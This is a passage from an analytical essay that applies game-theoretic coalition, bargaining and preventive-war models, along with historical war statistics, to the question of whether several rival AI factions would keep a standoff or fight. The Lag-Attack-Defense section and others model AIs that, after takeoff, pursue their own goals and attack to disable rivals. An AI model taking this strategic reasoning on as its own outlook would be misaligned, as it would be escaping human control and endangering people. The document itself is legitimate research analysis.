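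Wagner replied that this works only if the transfer is complete before the other attacker can respond. If the 35 per cent power has time to make a counter-offer, it and the victim will both prefer to join forces against the largest power. The speed at which resources can be transferred therefore affects whether a threatened power survives by fighting or by giving up resources. In either case, Wagner's most stable peaceful arrangements are unequal, which is hard to reconcile with Mearsheimer's view that equality keeps the peace.

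### Is three the most stable number?

Wagner found that systems with any number of powers from two to five can be stable, and that three is the most stable number in "a well-defined sense". This claim is fairly easy to check with a criterion from *The Balance of Power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989), which calls a power essential if adding it would make some losing coalition win. An essential power can always find someone who needs it. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose expect the other powers to divide up an inessential power's resources, because none of them has a reason to defend it.

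In these models, a power with more than half the total can take everything, so two powers both survive only if they are exactly equal. With three powers, if none has half or more, any two together have more than half, and all three are essential. With four, not all need be essential. If the shares are 32, 30, 28 and 10 per cent, any two of the larger three have a majority, while the smallest cannot form a majority with any single partner. The smallest is therefore inessential, and the model predicts that it will disappear.

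This problem is common with four powers. If every division of resources is equally likely, the smallest of the four is inessential in half of the cases where no power has a majority. So when no power has half of the resources, a system of three powers is safer than a system of four.

But three powers are also more likely to include one with a majority, which happens in three quarters of all possible divisions among three and only half of those among four. When both dangers are counted, all the powers survive in exactly a quarter of the divisions, whether there are three powers or four. Wagner's claim is right about rivals who already hold each other in check, but it is no reason to think that three rivals are more likely than four to reach that position.

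Rivals that all survive may still fight wars. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues that systems with three powers are more warlike than systems with two powers or with four or more. The article draws on the kingdoms of Alexander's successors in the third century BC, the Three Kingdoms of third-century China, and the Chinese dynasties of the sixth century. It finds that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, much as in the three-way duel, and that when one power suddenly declines, the other two race to seize what it has.

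None of this contradicts Wagner's model, in which the three powers may fight any number of wars as long as none is eliminated. Three cases are too few to establish how often such systems go to war, but they suggest that survival is not assured either, since the Three Kingdoms period ended in 280 with one ruler over all of China. Wagner also assumes a fixed total of resources, which leaves out the possibility that one power outgrows the others.

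### Partners who would be next

A rival might also refuse to join a profitable attack because victory would leave it alone with a stronger partner. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models this fear. In the model, any group with more than half of the remaining strength can eliminate everyone else without any loss to itself, and the strength of those eliminated is lost. Players cannot make binding promises. Each player wants above all to survive, and then to have as large a share of the remaining strength as possible.

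If three rivals have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them hold a majority of the total of 12 and could eliminate the third. But the stronger partner would then have more than half of the remaining strength and could eliminate the weaker. The weaker member of each possible pair foresees this and refuses to join, so no one attacks.

If a fourth rival with a strength of 3.5 joins the rivals with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the deadlock ends. Any three of the four have a majority and can eliminate the fourth. The three survivors would then be in the same deadlock as before, so it is safe to join a group of three. Each rival prefers the group with the smallest total strength, because that gives it the largest share. The rival with a strength of 3, for example, has a share of 3/10.5, or 29 per cent, in a group with the 3.5 and the 4, but only 25 per cent in a group with the 4 and the 5. The three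 weakest rivals therefore eliminate the strongest and then stop.

The same reasoning extends to larger numbers. Suppose all the rivals are nearly but not exactly equal. Two rivals are unsafe, because the slightly stronger one wins. Three are safe, because eliminating one would leave an unsafe pair. Four, five or six are unsafe, because three of them can eliminate the rest and then stop; even among six, the three strongest have just over half the power. Seven are safe again, since a majority needs at least four members and a group of four, five or six would break up. The next safe number is fifteen. Adding a rival may therefore help or hurt, depending on whether an attack would leave a smaller group that its members could trust to hold together.

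Making attack harder does not always help either. Suppose that a group needs more than two thirds of the remaining strength to eliminate the others. The 4 and the 5 together have 9 out of 12, which is enough to eliminate the 3. Afterwards the 5 has only 5/9 of what remains, which is too little to eliminate the 4. The stronger defence therefore makes it safe for the 4 and the 5 to eliminate the 3 together. In this example, some pair can safely eliminate the third rival whenever the required share is at least five ninths and less than three quarters. Everyone becomes safe again only when the required share reaches three quarters. A moderate advantage for defence would therefore protect both rivals when there are only two, but endanger one of them when there are three.

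All this depends on the absence of binding promises. If the 3 and the 4 could make a binding promise never to attack each other, they would eliminate the 5 and keep 3/7 and 4/7 of the remaining strength, which both would prefer to any other partnership. Wagner reached a similar conclusion about conquest. If attackers could commit to dividing a victim's resources so that neither became too strong, neither would need to change sides, and the victim could not escape conquest. Greater ability to make binding agreements may therefore reduce stability in Wagner's model. Wagner thought an earlier theory of coalitions by the political scientist William Riker went wrong because it assumed that coalition agreements can be enforced.

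The danger comes from promises that include some rivals and leave out others. A promise that bound all three would preserve the standoff or turn it into a merger. If AI factions can make more binding promises than states can, much would depend on whether all of them reach an agreement before any two do.

### Why friends and enemies form two camps

In the models so far, rivals choose partners by calculating who can beat whom. Structural balance theory leaves out strength and describes only whether relationships are consistent with each other. The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed the idea in the 1940s for people's attitudes, and mathematicians and social scientists later applied it to whole networks.

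The model is built from triangles of three powers, with each pair either friendly or hostile. A triangle is balanced if it has zero or two hostile ties and unbalanced if it has one or three. Equivalently, if friendship counts as +1 and hostility as −1, a triangle is balanced when its three ties multiply to +1. If there is one hostile tie, one power has two friends who are enemies of each other, and it will come under pressure to choose between them. If all three ties are hostile, two of the powers have a reason to join against the third.

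If every triangle is balanced, the powers are either all friends or split into two blocs, each friendly inside and hostile to the other. Any two friends of a given power must be friends with each other, or their triangle with that power would contain one hostile tie. Any two of its enemies must also be friends, or their triangle with it would contain three hostile ties. A friend and an enemy of that power must be enemies, or their triangle with it would contain only one hostile tie. The power and its friends therefore form one bloc, and its enemies, if it has any, form the other.

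Balanced patterns seldom arise by chance. Five powers have ten ties between them, and each tie can be friendly or hostile, which gives 1,024 possible patterns. Only 16 of these are balanced. In one, all five powers are friends, and in the other 15 they are divided into two blocs.

Antal, Krapivsky and Redner's *Social Balance on Networks* simulates two ways that powers might get from disorder to balance. In one, the powers repair a single unbalanced triangle at a time by changing one tie, without regard to the other triangles that contain it, so repairs keep unbalancing other triangles. If rivals in a triangle with one hostile tie are more likely to reconcile than to break off a friendship, everyone soon becomes friends. If they are less likely to reconcile, a large network takes an enormously long time to settle.

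In the other version, a tie changes only if this does not increase the total number of unbalanced triangles. The network settles quickly, and its final state depends on the initial share of friendly ties. If that share is below about 40 per cent, two camps of nearly equal size form. As it rises above that, the camps become more unequal, and beyond about two thirds everybody ends up in a single friendly group. Rivals who all begin as enemies would therefore tend to form two blocs of nearly equal size. However, these results describe large networks, and chance would play a greater part among five powers.

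Antal and colleagues apply the idea to the alliances that preceded the First World War. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia formed the Three Emperors' League in 1872 and revived it in 1881. Germany was trying to stay friendly with both Austria-Hungary and Russia, which were hostile to each other because of their rivalry in the Balkans. Germany's agreement with Russia lapsed in 1890, and between 1891 and 1894 Russia allied with France, Germany's other main opponent. Britain reached agreements with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allied with Italy since 1882, so by 1907 the six powers were divided into two camps of three. Antal and colleagues remark that balance may be a natural outcome but is not necessarily a good one.

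This single case is weak evidence, since it was chosen because it fits and the diagram leaves out some of the relations between the powers. A simpler explanation is that France, Russia and Britain all came to fear Germany. The final pattern was also less consistent than it looks, because Italy stayed neutral in 1914 and entered the war against Austria-Hungary in 1915.

The wider evidence is also mixed. Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) survey research on friendly and hostile ties in *Structural balance in complex networks* and conclude that the evidence is strongest for individual triangles and weakest for balance across a whole system. They also show that whether a given system counts as balanced depends on how researchers measure balance and what sort of random network they use for comparison. It is reasonable to expect inconsistent alignments among several powers to shift, but the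 evidence does not support a confident forecast that they will end in two blocs.

The sociologist James Davis proposed in 1967 that three mutual enemies should count as balanced, because the enemy of an enemy may still be an enemy. Under that definition, a balanced system can have any number of hostile camps. Three AI factions with incompatible goals could then stay hostile to one another indefinitely, as a three-way standoff requires.

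*Rational Instability in the Natural Coalition Forming* (Vinogradova and Galam, 2012) models countries whose hostilities are fixed by history and who can choose only which of two coalitions to join. Its example is Spain, England and France between 1521 and 1604, when war usually began between two of the three and the third then joined one side. Each country gains from being in the opposite coalition to an enemy and loses from sharing a coalition with one. With three mutual enemies and two coalitions, at least two enemies must share. Each country would most like to be alone, but only one can be, so Vinogradova and Galam conclude that the alignments never settle.

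However, the shifting could stop under the values used for illustration, which set hostility at 3 between Spain and England, 2 between Spain and France, and 1 between England and France. If England and France share a coalition against Spain, England's net gain is 3 − 1 = 2 and France's is 2 − 1 = 1. Either would make a loss by joining Spain instead. The alignments keep shifting only if the countries look beyond the next move and accept a loss now in the hope of a better position later.

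### The same rivals under different assumptions

A country in this last model wants to stand alone against two enemies because the model gives no advantage to numbers or strength. In the models of conquest and elimination, every rival tries to avoid that position.

Structural balance and the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also give different predictions for three mutual enemies with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. The strict version of structural balance predicts that two of them should become friends, while in the elimination model none of them would risk it. The models differ on how long a friendship lasts once the common enemy is gone. Structural balance treats two friends facing a common enemy as stable because it doesn't represent what happens after they win. That may be adequate when alliances serve mainly to deter, but when an alliance is likely to win outright and quickly, its members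 have to consider what will happen afterward.

The models that do take strength into account disagree too, as applying them to the same rivals makes plain.

| Strengths | Niou, Ordeshook and Rose | Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All survive | All survive |
| 3, 3.5, 4, 5 | All survive | The strongest falls |
| 10, 28, 30, 32 | The weakest falls | The strongest falls |

Suppose four rivals have strengths of 3, 3.5, 4 and 5. In the conquest model, the strongest can save itself by giving 3.75 to the rival with 4, which brings that rival to 7.75, half of the total, and leaves the strongest with 1.25. In the elimination model, rivals cannot transfer strength, so the strongest has nothing to offer, and its strength only makes the others' shares smaller.

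In the last row, the conquest model leaves the weakest rival, the 10, defenceless because no coalition needs its help to win. In the elimination model, the 28 has a strong reason to keep the 10 alive. The 28 and the 30 could eliminate the 32 without help, but if only those two remained, the 30 could then eliminate the 28. If the 10 also survives, the 30 has less than half of the remaining strength and cannot act alone.

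Which prediction is more plausible depends on what happens to a defeated rival's resources. If the victor captured land, factories and data centres intact, they would add to its strength, as the conquest model assumes. If the fighting destroyed them, or if their owner could wreck them before surrendering, the elimination model would be more accurate, and the strongest rival, not the weakest, would have the most to fear from the others.

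## Models of when a rival strikes first

The coalition models mostly hold each rival's strength fixed until someone attacks. If strengths change, a power that is falling behind has another reason to go to war, because it may do better by fighting now than by bargaining later, when it is weaker.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some division of the stakes that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, examines why rational states sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that they know things about their own strength or resolve that their rivals do not, and have an incentive to bluff. The other, called the commitment problem, is that a state may be unable to convince its rival that it will keep the bargain, even when both sides know everything relevant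 about each other.

Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated interaction supports cooperation in many games but not in this one, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate in the next round.

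A change in relative power creates the same difficulty. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) restates Fearon's model of preventive war, in which two powers divide a stake worth 1 in every period. The winner of a war gets the whole stake from then on, but the war destroys a fraction c of it. The rising power would win a war with probability p now and p + s later.

By fighting now, the declining power can expect (1 − p)(1 − c) per period. If it waits, the rising power will later insist on at least (p + s)(1 − c), since it could get that much by fighting. A patient declining power therefore attacks if

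s(1 − c) > c.

The left side is what the declining power loses by letting its chance of victory shrink, and the right side is what the war destroys.

Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the stake, and the rising power's chance of winning is about to go from 40 to 70 per cent. If the declining power fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the stake. If it waits, the rising power will be able to get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting, which leaves the declining power at most 0.44, so it attacks now. A permanent even split would be better for both, since each would get 0.5, while war now gives the declining power 0.48 and the rising power only 0.32. The rising power would promise such a split today, but once it could get 0.56 by fighting, it would no longer settle for 0.5.

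Under this condition, preventive attack requires the chance of victory to shift by more than c/(1 − c), which is 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the stake and 25 points if it destroys a fifth. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. Destructive weapons therefore discourage preventive attack in this model, if the attacker shares the losses.

The speed of the shift also matters, because Powell's general rule compares the change in power from one period to the next with what the two sides save by not fighting. If the shift from 40 to 70 per cent took ten years, a declining power that valued each year 5 per cent less than the one before would not need to attack, because the rising power could offer it a larger share each year to make up for the small loss to come. If the whole shift happened in one year, no share offered that year would be large enough.

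Sudden advances are especially dangerous. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects AI capabilities to grow in jumps, partly because AI systems may improve themselves, and argues that such jumps would make it hard for AIs and humans to strike credible bargains. He proposes capping increases in capabilities. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to states when one is about to build a superintelligence. Two AI factions could face an acute version of this problem if either expected the other to finish a much better successor within months.

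Bargaining can also fail when the disputed resource is itself a source of power. A faction that gives up computing power today will be weaker when its rival makes the next demand. According to Powell, small concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts the balance only slightly. War becomes a danger only when a single concession shifts the balance abruptly, by at least c/(1 − c), the same threshold as before.

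The commitment problem gives declining powers a motive to attack, but the model has trouble explaining attacks by rising powers, which should prefer to wait. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) cite Germany and Japan as states that were weak and rising when they entered the Second World War.

### The advantage of striking first

Even if neither side is growing faster, a power that holds back gives its rival the chance to attack first. Suppose that a power's chance of winning is higher by f if it strikes first and lower by f if its rival does. No peaceful division can satisfy both sides if

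2f(1 − c) > c.

Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, since waiting gives the other side the advantage. With a fifth of the stake at risk, the gap between striking first and striking second would again have to exceed 25 points.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, since European powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and were at peace. He thinks such advantages usually make other disputes harder to settle because they leave fewer bargains that both sides would keep. This argument is less reassuring about a new technology, because rivals that have just acquired it have no record of staying at peace while holding it.

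The gunslingers' problem arises only when attacking improves a side's chance of winning. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, fewer bargains will hold, but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, powers that care mainly about survival may become more cautious.

Rivals may also fight when neither would attack a peaceful opponent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* models an AI and human authorities who can each strike or hold back. The game has two equilibria: both strike or neither does. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. With several AI factions, each would need confidence that all the others will hold back, and losing confidence in one might be enough to make it strike.

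### Copeland's case against two powers

Fearon and Powell mostly model two powers, so they do not say whether preventive war becomes more likely as the number grows. Dale Copeland argued in 1996 that two-power systems are more dangerous, because a declining power with one near-equal rival has to win only one war. With several near-equals, it has to be far stronger than each of them, because even beating one would leave it exhausted while the others were still fresh. Copeland has applied this reasoning to cases ranging from Sparta's war with Athens to Germany's decision in 1914.

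Suppose the declining power has strength 10 and its only rival has strength 9. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, the declining power wins with probability 10/19, or 53 per cent, and has no rivals left if it does. Now add a third power, also with strength 9. If the two weaker powers combine against the declining power, its chance of winning falls to 10/28, or 36 per cent.

The third power may protect the victim even by staying out of the war, because fighting the victim would weaken the attacker. If both sides in a war lose the same amount, an attacker with strength 10 that defeats a rival with strength 9 has 1 left to face a third power that still has 9. It would have to start with more than 18 to defeat both rivals in turn. The requirement is lower if the larger force also suffers smaller losses. Lanchester's square law models combat in which a force's fighting power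 grows with the square of its size. Under this law, the attacker would have about 4.4 left after the first war and would need to start with more than 12.7 to win both.

Copeland's argument can be combined with the condition for preventive war. Suppose that one of the 9s is about to grow to 18.

| Rivals of the 10 | Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Share a war may destroy and still be worth starting |
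|---|---|---|---|
| One | 53% | 36% | Less than 14% |
| Two, acting together | 36% | 27% | Less than 8% |

An additional rival makes preventive war less attractive because the attacker is less likely to win and because the growth of any single rival changes the attacker's prospects less.

The cost of deterrence gives a similar result. A power may attack because it can't afford to deter its rival indefinitely, a worry President Eisenhower expressed about the Soviet Union in 1953. Powell points out that victory would free the resources spent on deterrence. But it would free all of them only if the power had one rival. A power that defeated one of four rivals would still have three to deter.

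One weakness in Copeland's case is that the third power may not stay neutral. If one of the 9s is about to double its strength, the other 9 has as much to fear as the 10 does and might join the attack, which would then succeed with probability 19/28, or 68 per cent. Another weakness is that a declining power with several neighbours may find allies who make war unnecessary. The number of powers thus affects both how hard it is to attack alone and how easy it is to find help for attack or defence.

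The argument also depends on victory weakening the winner. If the faction with strength 10 could disable one rival without losing any strength, it would face the other on the same terms as before. If it also captured the loser's resources, it would have 19 against 9. Bystanders would then have to intervene during the first war, because waiting would no longer improve their position. AI factions that fight mainly by breaking into each other's computers could realistically win without losing much strength.

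With more powers, more of them may also be in decline at any given time. Copeland shows why each one has less reason to attack, but the total risk of attack falls only if this outweighs the increase in possible attackers.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein designed their Lag-Attack-Defense model specifically for AI rivals. They circulated it in 2023 as a draft for comment, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal. The leader in this model, like a declining power, has a temporary advantage, but that advantage is a head start rather than greater strength.

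An attack permanently disables any AI that has not completed a defence and fails against any that has. Each AI first goes through a takeoff, which ends when it is freely pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. Takeoff takes the same time for the leader and the follower, so its length does not affect who wins. As in the first section, the leader wins if A < L + D, where A is its attack time, L is the follower's lag and D is the follower's defence time.

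The model therefore implies that the speed of takeoff is irrelevant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that its shape matters. If an AI needs nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent, a leader with a six-month head start would be superintelligent three months before its follower reached the nine-month point. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model this gap makes no difference, because a completed defence stops even a vastly superior attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the shape of takeoff would matter if success depended on relative capability, which seems the more realistic assumption. One reader of the draft objected that realistic models would tend to favour the leader, which could use its information and resources in many ways besides a single attack or defence.

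The lengths of the lag, the attack and the defence are unknown, but knowing which are longer may be enough to identify a winner. The leader certainly wins if defence takes longer than attack, even without a lag, or if the lag is longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. That person can conclude that the leader would win, because the lag is longer than the attack.

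| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Only if A < L + D |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Only if A < L + D |

The probability that only one AI survives is at least 0.92, the sum of the first four rows.

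A more precise estimate requires a probability distribution for each duration. The draft gives two examples with normal distributions, using the averages from the first section. The leader wins whenever L + D − A is positive. In the table, the number after each ± is a standard deviation.

| Lag | Attack | Defence | L + D − A | Probability that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 57 ± 3.3 | Almost 1 |
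| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | −12 ± 4.4 | 0.003 |

Both results look decisive partly because the standard deviations are small. If the lag and the attack time in the second row had standard deviations of 10 instead of 3, the leader would win about 20 per cent of the time. Nobody can predict these durations to within a few units, so the examples are more useful as illustrations of the method than as forecasts.

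### Failed attacks and uncertain leads

In the simplest version, the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then have it decide by the same rule as the attacker in the second section, comparing its chance of success with what it could gain and lose. If it would lose nothing by failing, any chance of success is enough. A leader with a 92 per cent chance holds back only if it would lose more than 11.5 times as much from failure as it would gain from victory. Failure might bring retaliation, a long war or the loss of trade, and the draft suggests that these losses grow with the number of rivals, since more rivals could impose sanctions.

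The follower almost always does best to defend itself, because being disabled is the worst outcome. It could attack instead, but it would win only if A + L < D, which requires a defence to take very much longer to build than an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to prefer attack to defence, because they think a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. That reasoning is doubtful, because a leader that spends its time on an attack has not built a defence, and the model stops after one round, before the surviving rival could hit back.

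Uncertainty about who is ahead makes attack less attractive. Suppose an attack takes 32 days to prepare, a defence takes 10, and the follower starts 25 days after the leader. The leader can win by attacking on day 32, because the follower's defence won't be ready until day 35, but an attack by the follower would fail. An AI that thinks it equally likely to be the leader or the follower has only a 50 per cent chance of winning by attacking, and it would hold back if failure would harm it more than victory would benefit it. It also needs defence more, since the other AI may already be preparing to strike.

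Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest giving AIs less information about their rivals. Fearon's work would suggest the opposite, since private information is one of his two causes of war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge the conflict and explain that information prevents war by helping rivals find a bargain, but their model rules out such bargains. They argue that a follower has no reason to make concessions because the leader could accept them and attack anyway. In their model, the side that is already stronger can't credibly promise not to attack, whereas in Fearon's account of preventive war it is the side that will be stronger later.

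If AIs can bargain after all, secrecy could do more harm than good. Another comment on the draft raised the possibility that AIs could make unbreakable agreements. Several AIs would then effectively merge, acting as one to pursue a compromise among their goals.

### More than two AIs

With more than two AIs, an attacker has to defeat every rival to be the only one left. It must satisfy A < L + D for each rival, and it may have to divide its resources among the attacks, which would slow each one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that having more AIs makes a single winner less likely and defence more attractive.

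But each additional AI is also another possible attacker. A rough calculation can compare the two effects. Suppose a leader has a 92 per cent chance of disabling any given rival, each AI has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to attack whatever the odds, and all these chances are independent.

| AIs | Chance that the leader could disable every rival | Chance that at least one AI would attack whatever the odds |
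|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 10% |
| 3 | 85% | 14% |
| 5 | 72% | 23% |
| 8 | 56% | 34% |

With eight AIs, a leader that cares only about total victory would hold back if the loss from failure were about 1.3 times the gain from victory. With two AIs, the loss would have to be 11.5 times the gain. Adding AIs therefore makes calculating attackers easier to deter but reckless ones more common, which could lead to more wars and fewer that end in total victory.

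The first effect disappears if the rivals all have the same weaknesses. A method that disabled one would then disable all of them, and the leader's chance of total victory would stay at 92 per cent however many rivals there were. Several copies of similar software would therefore offer much less protection than the same number of different AIs, which is partly why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend variety.

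The draft also assumes that an AI gains nothing from defeating only some of its rivals. In the example with an attack time of 32 days, a leader facing two equal followers could disable one on day 32. If it then needed another 32 days to disable the second, it would fail, because that follower would be safe from day 35. The model counts this as a failed attack, although the leader has removed half of its competition and perhaps captured its resources. If partial victories are worth having, additional rivals deter less than the model implies. A destructive war might also reduce three AIs to two, and the model would count this as a multipolar outcome, just like a peaceful standoff.

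The model also leaves out alliances. The two followers in this example could work together to find and repair their weaknesses. If this cut their defence time from 10 days to 5, both would be safe from day 30, two days before the leader could strike. But AIs could plan an attack together just as easily, and two of them might disable a third that neither could have disabled in time alone. Alliances would then prolong the standoff only if they shortened defence times enough to offset the faster attacks.

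## Statistical studies of wars under different numbers of powers

Political scientists have tried to settle the dispute between these theories by counting wars. They have found no consistent link between the number of powers and how often wars start. There is somewhat better evidence that wars grow larger when strength is spread among several powers.

These are different outcomes, and the number of deaths is another. Many studies count nation-months, the sum of the months each country spends at war. Three countries that fight for ten months produce 30 nation-months, and so do two countries that fight for fifteen. The measure combines how many countries take part with how long they fight, and it leaves out deaths.

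### Concentrated power

Much of this research uses data from the Correlates of War project, which records wars and national resources since 1816. Singer, who had argued alongside Deutsch that several powers are safer than two, founded the project. In 1972 he, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published a study of the great powers from 1820 to 1965. It measured how concentrated power was among them rather than how many there were. Greater concentration was associated with more war in the nineteenth century and less war in the twentieth.

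Their index, known as CON, became a standard measure. Ray and Bentley (2010), in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, describe almost four decades of research on it and mention a book that called it the best single predictor of conflict between states. The index takes the standard deviation of the powers' shares of total strength and divides it by the largest value possible for that number of powers. If sᵢ is the share of power i and n is the number of powers,

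CON = √[(Σsᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

CON is 0 if all the powers are equal and 1 if one of them has everything. If two of five powers hold 40 per cent each and the other three divide the rest equally, CON is 0.41. It is also 0.41 if one power holds 53 per cent and the other four hold about 12 per cent each. Waltz would call the first system bipolar, while a single power dominates the second. A system of two equal powers scores 0, and so does a system of five equal powers. A finding about concentration is therefore only indirect evidence about the number of powers.

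Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, separated the two things the index combines, the number of great powers and the inequality among them. He found an inverted U, with wars starting most often at middling levels of concentration and less often when power was more even or more concentrated. This result may conflict less with the 1972 study than it appears to, because Mansfield counted wars while the earlier study counted nation-months of war. The two world wars, which began when power was fairly evenly spread, add only two to a count of wars but make up a very large share of the nation-months.

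### Fewer wars or smaller ones

Wayman's study covers 1815 to 1965 and uses both measures of war. He called a period "power bipolar" if the two strongest countries together held more than half of the great powers' resources, and "power multipolar" otherwise.

| Share held by the two strongest | Share of years | Share of great-power wars begun | Share of those wars that were large |
|---|---|---|---|
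| More than half | 66% | 73% | About 25% |
| Half or less | 34% | 27% | About 75% |

Wars were slightly less frequent in the multipolar years, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in size, which Wayman measured in nation-months, was much greater. Wayman's figures imply that a multipolar year saw about 28 per cent fewer wars than a bipolar one, but about twice as many large wars. Wayman reports that the link between polarity and size weakens somewhat if one draws the dividing lines elsewhere.

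This is the opposite of what Rosecrance expected. It also conflicts with Michael Haas's *International Subsystems*, which compared historical systems in Europe, Asia and Hawaii and concluded that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars". Wayman objects that Haas seems to have classified each system by general impression, without saying whether he was counting powers or blocs. Haas's reason for choosing his method also made him more likely to report a coincidence. When he ran a factor analysis, which looks for variables that rise and fall together, the categories of polarity had no significant weight, and he gave more space to a different technique because it "does not bury the relationships one seeks to discover".

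More recent work on the length of wars also conflicts with Haas's findings. *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* (Nilsson, 2021) tested five measures of polarity on wars between 1816 and 1992, using a model of how likely an ongoing war is to end at any given time. Wars lasted longer on average when there were more poles. Nilsson describes the support for this finding as initial, but it fits Wayman's result, since longer wars produce more nation-months of war.

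The link between several powers and larger wars is the closest these studies come to a consistent finding. Wayman and Nilsson both found it, but they studied largely the same wars, including both world wars, so their results support it less strongly than two independent findings would.

Wayman's definition of bipolarity is also very broad. Three equal powers would count as bipolar, since any two of them hold 67 per cent. Only about 20 of his roughly 100 bipolar years can fall after 1945, and most of the others belong to a period that Waltz and Mearsheimer regard as multipolar. The study is therefore a poor test of their claims about two superpowers. It does suggest that wars stay smaller when two members of a larger group are well ahead of the rest, and most of the evidence for this predates nuclear weapons.

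### Counting blocs as well as powers

Wayman's data support his view that powers and blocs are separate matters. Over the whole period, the correlation between the share held by the two strongest powers and his measure of alliances was only 0.01.

To measure alliances, he defined a bloc as a set of great powers that all had defence pacts with one another. He added the number of blocs to the number of powers outside them, then divided by the total number of great powers. Six powers without alliances score 1, and six powers in two blocs of three score 0.33.

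After alliances had loosened over five years, the next five tended to have less war in the twentieth century (a correlation of −0.48) but more in the nineteenth (0.31). Wayman suggests that nineteenth-century governments left their blocs when they expected war, to keep their choice of allies open. Rising hostility would then have caused both the looser alliances and the wars.

A similar explanation could undermine the twentieth-century result. If governments tightened their alliances because they expected war, two tight blocs were more a sign that war was coming than a cause of it. The test also cannot show that blocs make wars start more often, which is Wayman's theory, because it measured nation-months of war rather than the number of wars.

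An earlier study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita reached the opposite conclusion about the twentieth century. He found more war when there were more pairs of poles (a correlation of 0.32), and especially when the number of pairs had recently risen (0.52). However, he counted clusters of allies among all states as poles, not only the great powers. One of his eleven clusters in 1960 consisted of Finland and Mongolia, and it raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did. The 1950s were among the four most multipolar decades by his measure, but the most bipolar since the Napoleonic Wars by Wayman's.

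Wayman compared his own measure with eight published ones and found that some of them were negatively correlated with each other. Charles Ostrom and John Aldrich reworked Bueno de Mesquita's data to count only clusters that included a great power. Wayman summarises their results as showing that the mere number of independent actors may not matter very much.

In *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, Bueno de Mesquita (1978) looked separately at the number of poles, how tightly each one held together and how distinct they were. He found no support for the usual hypotheses about polarity. He also questioned their shared assumption that uncertainty depends on the number of poles, and suggested that it comes from changes in the structure of the system. If so, a standoff among five rivals might be most dangerous when one drops out or a sixth appears.

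### Older systems

Studies that begin in 1815 or 1816 include only one period when two powers were far stronger than all others. Earlier history offers more examples. *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War* (Hopf 1991) compared Europe in 1495–1521, when it had several great powers, with Europe in 1521–59, when it had two. Wars were about equally frequent in both periods.

Hopf attributes this to the offence-defence balance, which did not change much either. He defines it broadly to include military technology, how easily conquered resources add to a victor's strength, and what leaders believe about strategy. His comparison is good evidence that a change in the number of powers need not change how often they fight, but it is weaker evidence for his explanation. Because the offence-defence balance stayed much the same, we cannot tell from this case what would have happened if it had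 changed.

Studies of longer periods do not support that explanation. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) found that war was less frequent when attack had the advantage. The usual theory also predicts that wars will be shorter at such times, but *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma* (Nilsson, 2012) found that wars between 1817 and 1992 did not follow this pattern.

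*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* covers more of the ancient world. It counts "central wars", intense wars that involve most of a system's great powers and may threaten the survival of at least one. Its three systems with three powers had nine such wars in 174 years. It compares these with six two-power systems that lasted 1,015 years in total, and with Jack Levy's list of ten central wars in Europe between 1556 and 1945. It also gives figures from a larger dataset.

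| Number of powers | Average years per central war | Average years per central war, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 35 | 31 |
| Three | 19 | – |
| More than three | 39 | 85 |

The first set of figures shows almost no difference between systems with two powers and systems with more than three. In the larger dataset, central wars are nearly three times as frequent with two powers as with more than three. Systems with three powers look the most warlike in both, but nine wars are too few to give a precise rate. If such wars start at random, the true average could plausibly be between one every 10 years and one every 42 years.

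The definition of a central war also makes systems with few powers look worse. A war between two of three great powers counts because it involves most of them, while the war between France and Prussia in 1870 does not, because it involved only two of about six. This rule may explain part of the difference between systems with three powers and those with more.

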